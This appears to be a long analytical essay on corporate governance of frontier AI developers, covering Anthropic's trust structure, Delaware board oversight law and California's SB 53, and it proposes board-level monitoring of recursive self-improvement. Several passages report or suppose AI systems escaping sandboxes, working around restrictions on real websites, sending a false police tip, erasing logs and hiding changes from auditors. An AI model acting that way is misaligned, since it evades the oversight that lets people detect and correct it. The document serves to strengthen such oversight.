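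The founders also have some influence over how the board organizes itself. Because one group holds most of the general votes, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and lets it skip some governance rules. Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, but Financial Express reports that its nominating and governance committee will include at least one director who is not independent. That committee normally screens board candidates, but it cannot stop the trust from electing whomever it likes.

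Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust. Under an earlier version of the policy, the trustees also received the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. The current policy relies on broader risk reports. The trust can request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers, according to *The Filing*, a post on the personal blog thesythesis.ai.

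The right to an outside review may be the trust's most useful power over the self-improvement loop. Four part-time trustees cannot tell whether managers have underestimated how fast Claude is speeding up research, but outside reviewers such as METR have a much better chance, and the trustees can show their findings to the directors. The policy still leaves the decision with the board, and a board majority can also change the policy. If four directors wanted to raise the threshold for automated research, the trustees would have to be consulted and could object, but they could stop the change only by replacing directors before the vote.

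### From an investors' kill switch to a founders' one

Until the public offering, Anthropic's investors could overrule the trust. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the majority required would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this power a failsafe, while Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, call it a kill switch. The designers regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes.

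Critics thought the failsafe might make the arrangement worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complains that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was hard to answer while the terms were secret. In October, loops searched the company's charter and found that the Class T share could be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

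The structure adopted for the offering puts the founders in a much stronger position. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

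Suppose the trust's four directors vote to stop a training run for six months, and the founders think this will give the lead to a less careful rival. Founder LLC can replace any of the other three directors, but the trust's four would still have a majority. A stockholder resolution cannot order the board to restart the run. The founders would have to overrule the trust, and they need the employees to do that. Those who have pledged the most stock to charity would have the most votes.

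An employee in that position has different motives from an investment fund. She has already promised to give away some of the money that a faster launch would bring, and she may have joined Anthropic because she was worried about AI. But she probably still owns other shares, works for the founders and trusts their judgment more than that of trustees she has never met. OpenAI's staff decided the outcome of the November 2023 crisis by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote.

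Public investors seem to have lost most of the power that the old failsafe gave stockholders, because they cannot reach a majority of general votes by themselves, let alone a supermajority. The trust is therefore safer from investors who want higher returns but more exposed to the people its directors are supposed to supervise.

### When the founders leave

Founder LLC loses its control once it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, and the Class E shares expire at the same time. The founders and employees could then no longer combine to overrule the trust. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep choosing a majority of the board, and Class A stockholders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then run the company.

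KSL reports that Anthropic will also have a staggered board after the founders leave. With a staggered board, stockholders vote on only some of the seats each year, so an outsider needs longer to take over the company. At Anthropic, even an investor who eventually won every seat open to stockholders would hold three of seven.

The trust would be strongest only in that period, which could be decades away. If four founders retired tomorrow, the other three would still control the Class F share. If Anthropic's forecasts about automated research are roughly right, the most important decisions about the loop will come within a few years, while the founders are still there. For now, their personal judgment therefore matters more than anything the trust might do later.

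### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter doubt that mission guardians are a good idea because they are "agents without principals". Nobody can replace them, and nobody can tie their pay to results, since there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Most critics expect guardians to be too weak. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but worry more that guardians will be reckless. Drawing mainly on the example of an ice cream company, they warn of "double trouble", in which guardians harm both investors and the cause they were appointed to protect.

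Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, were known for their progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business for $326 million in 2000, it agreed to a separate Ben & Jerry's board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

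For about two decades the two sides settled their arguments in private. Then in July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors considered sales there inconsistent with the company's values. Supporters of Israel organized boycotts of both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor became involved. The independent directors and Unilever then fought three legal proceedings against each other, one of which was still running in May 2026. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company's market value fell by billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

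The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the old license had run out, a campaign to end the sales led Unilever to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses into another company, which partly freed it from the problem.

The financial damage is harder to attribute than the sequence of events suggests. Unilever also made an unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022, and its shares dropped sharply on the news, so some of the lost billions were unrelated to ice cream. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though this is no reason to dismiss his account.

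### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors and whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors in the first two had no way to dismiss the guardians, and both companies had a public crisis. Anthropic had avoided such a crisis, and Fried and Reiter suggest that its kill switch may be the reason.

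Two failures out of two is weak evidence about how often such arrangements fail. If every arrangement of this kind had the same chance of ending in a crisis, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 16 percent to 100 percent. Time also matters, since Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted 21 years before their crisis, longer than many ordinary boards go without a damaging fight. Anthropic's trust was less than three years old when the paper appeared and had held a board majority for a few weeks, if at all, so its lack of a crisis proves very little about the kill switch.

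The comparison group is also small because of how Fried and Reiter define it. They leave out Bosch and Patagonia, where a mission-minded owner has no outside investors to override. They also leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey, which have outside investors, on the grounds that the controlling foundation or trust wants much the same things as those investors. These exclusions are reasonable, since a foundation that gets richer when its company sells more has little reason to overrule investors. But Novo Nordisk and Hershey suggest that control by a mission body can work when the conflict with profit is mild. How severe that conflict is at an AI company depends on decisions that have not come up yet.

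Guardians can have enough power to start a fight but too little to win it, which also complicates the argument that they do too much. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors could announce a boycott but could not enforce it, because Unilever controlled operations. At OpenAI, the directors could dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep the staff. In both cases the guardians lost and the mission suffered. One could conclude that guardians should have less power, so that they start fewer fights, or that they should have more. Fried and Reiter recommend a kill switch chiefly to protect investors, and they concede that it reduces the guardians' ability to achieve their mission.

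Anthropic's new structure has some of the same weakness. Four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei over the objections of the founders, who might then persuade the employees to help overrule the trust. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether such a thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. It now looks possible but unlikely, because the trustees would have to choose directors who would dismiss Amodei, and those directors owe duties to stockholders that OpenAI's nonprofit board did not.

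### Or do guardians give in?

The more common criticism is that guardians gradually stop resisting pressure. An unsigned 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls this "amoral drift" and concludes that it may be inevitable. A developer that needs another round of funding has to satisfy the people providing it. A cloud company that supplies the chips can ask for favors, and a founder seen as irreplaceable can threaten to leave. The note adds another source of pressure, employees with large shareholdings. It calls them "superstakeholders" and argues that they will care more about profit than about the social mission.

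This can happen even if the trustees are honest. A trustee who blocks a profitable release upsets people she works with every month, to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. She can usually find a respectable reason to let it through, particularly if a rival will release something similar anyway. After several such decisions, people may no longer expect the trust to use its powers, even if it formally keeps them all.

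Some events at Anthropic fit this account. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job with the company he oversees has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, although nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. His departure left the trust with three of its five seats filled until Stubbs joined, and for much of the year the trust also had an empty seat on the board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public offering to increase the pressure on the governance structure.

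This could be ordinary slowness in filling difficult positions. The drift theory is hard to test from outside, because a trust that never blocks anything looks the same whether its members are satisfied or have given up. A better test would be how the directors respond to a request that would hurt the business, such as keeping a human approval requirement that delays every training run by several weeks. The minutes of that discussion would be better evidence than any number of appointments, but boards rarely publish them.

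Guardians can also lose power when a company needs money and renegotiates their role, as OpenAI did in 2025. Fried told Fortune that if the remaining restrictions hurt the price of OpenAI's shares in a future offering, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. Anthropic's offering also changed the balance of power, but in favor of its founders. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the founders or the trustees turn out to be more careful, which nobody knows yet.

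### The case for a trust

The trust's designers set out to address a gap in public benefit corporation law. The statute permits directors to weigh safety against profit, but in most such companies only stockholders elect the board, so a director who repeatedly and lawfully chose safety might still lose her seat. Under the trust, people with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the directors. This does not change those directors' fiduciary duties, but it removes one strong reason for them to favor profit when the interests are closely balanced.

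The argument seems sound as far as it goes. The trustees only have to choose sensible directors and not punish them for an expensive decision, which is much easier for part-time outsiders than confronting management over a particular model. The design is therefore more likely to resist drift than one that relies on guardians to veto releases. But if the trustees choose badly, the mistake may become clear only after an important decision has gone wrong.

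Fried and Reiter object that even excellent trustees will do the public little good if only one or two developers have such guardians, because rivals will take whatever profitable opportunities those developers turn down. This is a serious problem for decisions such as refusing to sell a model that others already sell. It is less convincing for the self-improvement loop, where one careless company could cause a disaster by itself, so one developer's restraint would remove at least one source of danger.

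They also predicted that after the failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, few companies would deliberately choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Six months later, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, even though the power to overrule the trust lay with the founders and employees, not with investors. The stock opened 34 percent above the offering price. Being unable to dismiss the guardians did not deter these investors, though they may have expected the founders to look after their interests.

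## Must the board oversee the self-improvement loop itself?

Even excellent directors cannot restrain a research program they don't know about. Delaware law addresses this through the oversight duty, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system and respond to its warnings. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the duty very probably covers the self-improvement loop, so their boards need regular reports on whether people still control it. The duty is settled law, but applying it to the loop is a prediction, since no court is known to have applied it to AI. Directors who make a serious effort rarely breach the duty.

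### Caremark's doctors

Caremark International, a health care company, relied partly on payments from the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law prohibited it from paying doctors to refer patients in those programs, though it could hire doctors as consultants or fund their research. In 1994 prosecutors alleged that more than $1.1 million had gone to one Minneapolis doctor to get him to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and settlements. Stockholders brought a derivative suit against the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

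In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) reviewed a settlement that gave the company a new compliance committee but no money. To decide whether it was fair, he had to assess the strength of the claim being settled. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors need not run "a corporate system of espionage" when they have no reason to suspect wrongdoing. Allen read that case narrowly. He wrote that directors may assume employees are honest, but must still try in good faith to make sure that information about the company's legal compliance and performance reaches them in time.

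Allen left the details of the system to the directors' business judgment. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and he called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. Caremark's directors, whose case gave the duty its name, had probably done their job. The company had 7,000 employees in ninety branches, but it also had written rules on contracts with doctors, an ethics hotline, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor's report that found no material weaknesses. Allen thought the claims against the directors "extremely weak" and approved the settlement.

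Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. The Delaware Supreme Court moved it to the duty of loyalty in 2006, in a case about the bank AmSouth. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, some of AmSouth's customers had taken part in a Ponzi scheme, and its employees had not complied with a law on reporting suspicious activity. The bank paid $50 million in fines. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) quotes the test the court adopted, under which directors are liable only if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls" or consciously failed to monitor the system they had.

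AmSouth's directors won because they had put considerable resources into compliance. But treating oversight as part of the duty of loyalty put oversight failures outside the exculpation clause, so directors who breach the duty can be personally liable for damages. To hold them liable, a stockholder has to prove bad faith.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

For more than a decade after Stone, many boards could assume that almost any compliance program would protect them. Then the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009, inspectors had found condensation dripping into cartons, dirty equipment and, on one visit, a spider and its web near the ingredients. Five tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, came back positive in 2013, and ten more did in 2014.

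Managers knew about the tests, but listeria does not appear in the minutes of the 2014 board meetings. The directors were told in September that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. When Blue Bell recalled some products in February 2015, the directors left the response to management, and a month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and staff. Three people died, and Blue Bell closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to accept an expensive rescue from a private investor.

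The trial judge dismissed the stockholder's oversight claim against Blue Bell's directors. The company had safety manuals, outside audits and regular government inspections, so he thought the stockholder was merely complaining that the controls had worked badly. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed that decision for a unanimous court. The manuals and audits belonged to management, while the board had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must pass on important reports. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so a board that had made no effort to hear about it could have acted in bad faith.

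This should make frontier developers uncomfortable, because their safety teams, test results and published policies can all exist without a director hearing about them. Blue Bell's managers told the board about the good audit but not the bad tests, and managers at an AI developer facing a launch date could easily do the same.

The ruling has limits. Strine had to assume that the stockholder's factual allegations were true, and he decided only that the suit could continue. He also stressed that directors have great discretion in designing an oversight system, provided they try. The law firm Jones Day called the facts unusual in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), and few large companies have a board that never discusses the company's main safety risk.

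### Boards that had the warnings

Clovis Oncology had no medicine on the market and one very promising lung cancer drug in trials. The trial's rules counted a patient as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumor had shrunk. Managers told investors that about 60 percent of patients had responded, but that figure included unconfirmed responses. According to a later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the confirmed figure was 40 percent. Clovis raised $287 million while the higher figure was public.

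The board in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* had an oversight system, since it had a compliance committee and discussed the drug trial at every meeting. Slights (2019) let the claim continue on the other ground, that the directors had seen the warnings and consciously ignored them. Several directors were experts in the field, and their own slides labeled some of the results unconfirmed. Slights doubted that the stockholders could easily prove that ignoring the warnings had caused the company's loss, since the drug may simply not have worked.

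An AI board could repeat this mistake almost exactly. Suppose a slide lists a new model as passing 95 percent of its safety tests, with a footnote that the figure excludes tests the company had not finished. Directors who have read the footnote and know that their own policy requires every test cannot later rely on the 95 percent figure.

According to Casebriefs' *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the danger in the Boeing case came from software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading, and Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the judge let both kinds of oversight claim proceed because stockholders had adequately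 alleged that Boeing's board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two.

Boeing was a large, established company with many products, and its directors did hear about risk in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* concludes that general risk oversight and occasional updates from managers may not be enough when the risk is mission-critical. An annual presentation on "AI risk" could also be too little at a developer whose models change every few weeks.

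None of these three rulings found that a director had breached a duty. Each judge decided that the stockholders' allegations, if true, were serious enough for the case to proceed. A suit over Meta that went to trial in July 2025 may have been the first oversight claim against a public company's directors to get that far. The three rulings are therefore better evidence of which boards will have to defend themselves in court than of which directors will have to pay.

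### Officers have a smaller version of the duty

McDonald's dismissed its head of human resources amid allegations of sexual misconduct and a wider failure to deal with harassment. In January 2023, Judge Travis Laster refused to dismiss a claim that this officer had breached his own duty of oversight. Stanford Law School's summary of the rule is that officers must gather information within their areas of responsibility and report red flags to the board. The stockholder must show bad faith, as in a claim against a director.

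At an AI developer, this rule would apply to the people who run automated research. A head of research who learns that models have begun to erase their own logs and tells nobody above her is in a worse position than directors who never heard about it. She may also face a claim for gross negligence, since an exculpation clause cannot protect officers in a derivative suit. Still, the rule is fairly new, and Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that lawyers still debate it. The judge in the Boeing case dismissed the claims against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

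### From ice cream to the loop

The Stanford Law School post applies these cases to recursive self-improvement. It argues that if a company's core systems depend on self-improvement, the safety and controllability of that process are central to everything the company does. They are therefore a mission-critical risk, and the board must have a system that reports on them. A design that lets models change their own training without logs or human approval deprives that system of the information it needs. Directors who knew this and proceeded may have acted in bad faith. The post acknowledges that no court has adopted this argument, and each part of it needs testing separately.

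Anthropic's directors could hardly deny that the loop is central to their business, because the company has told investors so. This is more debatable at Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. The paper replies that a company with ten product lines has more to lose than a company with one if all ten run on the same self-improving system. That is right, but whether all ten do run on it is a question of fact. The paper also suggests that a logistics firm whose routing software rewrites itself overnight might make a clearer test case than a frontier lab. This seems unlikely, since bad routes mostly cause late deliveries, and judges have reserved their strictest language for risks to life and to legal compliance.

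The argument is weakest where it moves from "central" to "mission-critical". Blue Bell's recipes were central to its business too, but nobody suggests that its board had a legal duty to monitor them. Food safety was different because contaminated ice cream can kill people and because federal and state law regulated the factories. Slights wrote in Clovis that boards must oversee more rigorously when outside regulations govern a company's mission-critical operations. The self-improvement loop clearly meets the safety condition but only partly meets the legal one, since little law applied to AI research inside a company until California and others began to pass AI safety statutes.

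A judge might not require a binding law. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, reads the cases as leaving room for a duty to oversee a mission-critical risk that no binding law covers, if the company depends on the activity to an extraordinary degree, the risk is widespread, and voluntary rules show that companies ought to act. The self-improvement loop fits that description well. Anthropic depends on it, and both the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the developers' own safety policies call for monitoring. But the paper draws this category from a case that the stockholders lost.

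The claim about logs and approval gates is easier to accept. When a model changes the software that trains its successor, anyone investigating a later failure needs to know what changed, when, and who approved it. If every round overwrites that record, managers eventually have nothing to audit or report to the board. Directors who allow this come close to doing what Stone condemns, which is disabling themselves "from being informed of risks or problems requiring their attention."

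Not every missing control breaches the duty. Allen left the design of the system to directors, and the Stanford Law School author agrees that a board may reject a particular control. The author's economic argument is less convincing. The author reasons that companies skip monitoring as a rational choice, because it is expensive and experts are scarce, and infers that the resulting failure is deliberate. But when an engineer switches off logging to save computing time, that does not make the failure deliberate on the directors' part. And if the directors did weigh the cost of monitoring against its benefits, the business judgment rule protects that kind of decision.

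The answer therefore depends on what the directors knew and what they tried to find out. Suppose engineers at Corvane, the hypothetical developer, propose letting models change the training software without human approval, which would save three weeks on every new model. The head of safety writes that the logging system cannot record the models' actions fast enough, and that within two months nobody will be able to reconstruct what the models have done.

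If the directors read her memo, insist on slower changes to the riskiest code and ask for a monthly report, they have made a business judgment, even if it later proves disastrous. If they read it, approve the plan as it stands and ask for no further information, a stockholder has a strong claim of bad faith. They could also face a bad-faith claim if the memo never reaches them because Corvane has no process for sending such memos to the board. Nobody had told Blue Bell's directors about the listeria, and the claim against them rested on their failure to arrange to be told. The paper says, in discussing California's AI safety statute, that only a board that was told of its obligations and ignored them has a bad-faith problem, which would be too lenient as a general rule.

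Becoming a public benefit corporation probably does not protect a board that fails to monitor. The protection in section 365(c) covers a failure to balance competing interests, but having no reporting system is a different failure, which harms stockholders as well as outsiders. No court has considered the point, but a stockholder who could not recover damages for a badly balanced decision might still sue over the lack of oversight.

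### The reply from SolarWinds

The best precedent for an AI company's directors involves SolarWinds, which sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers corrupted the company's updates and used them to enter the systems of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle (2022), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

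The judge accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for companies that provide online services, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, but the stockholders still lost because they had not shown bad faith. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk unless the directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law. An AI board could argue that a runaway research program, however severe the danger, is the same kind of business risk. If a court agreed, stockholders would have to prove more than that the loop is mission-critical.

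In SolarWinds, outside criminals caused the harm. If a frontier developer's self-improvement loop went wrong, its own models would cause the harm, much as Blue Bell's own factories contaminated the ice cream. A company also has far more control over what its models may do than over foreign hackers. These differences make the loop look more like a product safety problem, though a judge could still follow SolarWinds.

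The Stanford Law School author advises general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) to present the loop to directors as a matter of safety and legal compliance, and never just as a way to make research more efficient. This is sensible, but describing a business risk that way in the minutes does not make it a legal obligation. The description can show that the directors understood the danger, which helps them if they responded and hurts them if they did nothing. Keeping thinner minutes to avoid that exposure would be a mistake after Marchand, where the stockholder's best evidence was the absence of any discussion of food safety in Blue Bell's minutes.

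*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of 14 May 2026. Oversight posts on the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed no such ruling by mid-November, though the blog is not a complete record of court rulings. That month, the blog also linked to news of a Delaware fiduciary suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but that is a financing dispute rather than an oversight claim.

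### What would count as a red flag?

Directors can consciously ignore a warning only if it is visible to them. Slights wrote that red flags are useful only if somebody points them out to a director or a careful observer would see them, and that a careful observer watches the company's mission-critical compliance issues. A strange entry in a training log is therefore not a red flag for the board until the engineer who saw it reports it and the report reaches the directors.

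Matera also describes "second-order" red flags, signs that the monitoring itself has failed, which matter a great deal for the loop. A director should ask whether an AI monitor still works if it reports the same low number of problems every month while the models it watches become far more capable. The director should ask the same question after hearing about a problem from a whistleblower or a customer before the company's own systems detect it.

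The incidents of 2026 show both kinds. A week before OpenAI's escaped agents crashed one of its servers, the company's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that the test could continue. That activity was plainly a red flag for the responders, but it was one for the directors only if someone told them, and whether anyone did is not public. If OpenAI had no rule requiring such news to go to the board or its safety committee, a stockholder could compare the company to Blue Bell. If the directors did know and let the tests restart after the crash without asking what had changed, the Boeing case would be a closer comparison.

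Anthropic's models did less damage, but the company was slow to notice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The police marked it as spam but, according to Fortune, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay is a red flag about the company's monitoring, and a more serious warning for the board than the tip itself.

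Anthropic's directors had another such warning when the company admitted to investors that it had noticed one acceleration in its research only afterwards. Federal law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement for its shares, so Anthropic's board would find it very hard to argue that it did not know the company's measurements could lag behind the self-improvement loop.

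These incidents do not mean that either board has breached its duty. Both companies responded, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Directors who respond to a warning in good faith generally win, even if the response proves inadequate. A stockholder would also need to show a loss to the company, and a tip in a spam folder causes almost none. The incidents matter more for the next case, because if agents escape again through a weakness that these reports described, the directors will not be able to call the escape unforeseeable.

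### A reporting system for the loop

Because Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety committees, a claim that either company had no oversight system would probably fail, as it did in Clovis. The claim would be stronger if the committee heard only about models nearing release, since the self-improvement loop runs on models that may never be released. A committee also has to do its job. In a case about the vehicle parts maker Kandi, summarized by Stanford Law School, an audit committee had received its auditor's warnings for years without acting on them, and the judge refused to accept the mere trappings of oversight as a defense.

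The system below is a proposal for a company like Corvane. No court has required it, and a committee that receives a genuine quarterly report on the loop might well be enough to defeat a claim that the board had no system. The Stanford Law School author suggests a single "governance pack" covering the system's design, logs, approval gates and incident plans, which directors could receive once and then update. The table adds the figures that change from month to month and shows what the company should stop in response to each.

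| What the board committee receives | From whom | How often | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of model-building that AI leads, and code changes merged without human review | Head of research | Monthly | The share passes the limit the board last approved |
| A test of whether auditors can trace 30 random changes to the training software | Internal audit | Monthly | Auditors cannot trace one of them |
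| Safety results for internal models, including failed and unfinished tests | Head of safety | Monthly, and before staff use a new model for research | A required test is missing or a result is outside its limit |
| Escapes, bypassed approval gates and actions on outside systems | Head of security | Within 24 hours | Any escape or bypass |
| Review of the whole system | An outside evaluator | Twice a year | The evaluator cannot get the records it needs |

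The self-improvement loop changes too fast for quarterly reports, which MoFo describes as common for AI and which many boards would choose. At the average rate Anthropic reported between March and August, the share of model-building that Claude leads grows by about 4.6 percentage points a month, so a board with quarterly reports could miss a change of nearly 14 points between reports. Monthly figures to a committee of three non-management directors would reduce that to about 5 points, and the full board could still discuss the subject once a quarter.

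The test of the logs is cheap because it relies on a sample. If auditors could not trace 10 percent of all changes, the chance that 30 random ones would all look fine is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 percent.

So the auditors would find a problem of that size about 96 percent of the time, without reading thousands of changes. But if only 1 percent of changes were untraceable, they would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. A model that deliberately hid its changes might also leave records that looked complete. The committee should therefore also ask for a full review of the few changes that affect safety tests, monitoring or the approval gates.

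AI monitors will have to do much of the everyday reading. Helleringer and Möslein, whom Stanford Law School cites, argue that directors may one day count as poorly informed if they fail to use such tools. No court has adopted this theory of the duty of care. Matera points out that directors who rely on AI monitoring must reassess it periodically. At Corvane, internal audit could plant a few harmless violations each month and report how many the monitor caught.

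A halt needs to be narrow enough that people will use it. An untraceable change should stop only further changes to the training software, and an escape should stop only the test or training run involved. The head of safety should be able to order the halt alone. Only the committee should be able to lift it, and it should meet within perhaps three days to hear what went wrong and what has changed. If the committee cannot meet in time, the work should stay stopped, because otherwise busy directors would approve every restart by failing to meet.

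Fixed triggers can help stockholders sue, because a board that ignores its own limit creates evidence against itself. But directors can still override a trigger. If they examine the problem, conclude in good faith that the limit was too strict and record their reasons, they have made a business judgment. The record matters because stockholders can demand some of the company's documents before they sue. Boards should therefore document their safety oversight in a form they can hand over, as Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) advises.

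The reports should go straight to the committee, with a copy to the chief executive, so that managers cannot withhold bad audit or test results. Corvane should also treat a missing report as a trigger in itself, because if the head of research is too busy to count the changes that no person reviewed, the company is probably making too many of them.

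## When does the law take the choice away from the directors?

Corvane's directors may override their own halt triggers if they act in good faith and record why, but Delaware law forbids them to knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that would be. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who do so. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that cover at least part of the self-improvement loop. These laws mostly require developers to adopt safety rules, follow them and report what goes wrong, and they leave most decisions about the loop to the board.

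### The Massey rule

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had a long record of safety violations, and stockholders sued its directors and officers for tolerating them. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, refused to block the company's sale in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), but he thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. A Delaware corporation may seek profit only by lawful acts, so a director who knowingly causes it to break the law is disloyal even if the stockholders end up richer.

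The rule forbids directors from choosing to break the law because the fine is smaller than the cost of complying. Suppose a required safety report would delay one of Corvane's models for a week, costing $10 million a day, and the fine for skipping the report is $1 million. Skipping it would save the company $69 million. A judge would easily accept skipping an optional report to save money as a business judgment, but because this report is required, a record of the calculation would be evidence of bad faith. The exculpation clause would then not cover the directors.

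Becoming a public benefit corporation does not seem to change this. Section 365 lets directors balance interests only among lawful choices, so directors who concealed an incident because they honestly thought the publicity would help a reckless rival would still be breaking the law.

The violation must be knowing. Directors who accept their lawyers' honest reading of an unclear provision are not disloyal just because a judge later reads it differently. This gives directors a lot of latitude under the new AI laws, whose main terms courts have yet to interpret.

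A voluntary promise restricts directors much less than a law does, since they can usually withdraw it if they think that is best for the company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index in which the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. If a statute had required those pauses, the companies would have needed the legislature's agreement to weaken or abandon them.

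### California turns promises into duties

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A fall in the company's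 share price does not count as property damage.

Much of this applies even to models used only inside the company. In its framework, the developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risk of models getting around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Stanford Law School reads this as covering self-improvement experiments, which seems right, because those experiments are internal use. The public learns less, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the developer must publish a safety report on a new model only when outsiders get access.

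SB 53's most important provision for directors penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into rules the state can enforce. If Corvane's framework promises that a person will approve every change to the training software, and its directors knowingly let models skip that approval, they have caused the company to violate California law. Under the Massey rule, knowingly causing that violation is also a breach of the duty of loyalty in Delaware. If Corvane had made the same promise only in a blog post, dropping it would ordinarily be a business decision.

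The directors can also change the framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so Corvane could abolish its approval gate, let models change the training software the next day and tell the public a month later. The statute penalizes a board for ignoring its own rule, so the board can avoid the penalty by repealing the rule first. The statute also gives cautious lawyers a reason to draft vague frameworks or to keep the strictest promises in another document. OpenAI has promised to stop development at a critical level of ability in AI research. If that promise appears only in its Preparedness Framework, and not in the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote partly for SB 53, California may be unable to penalize a breach.

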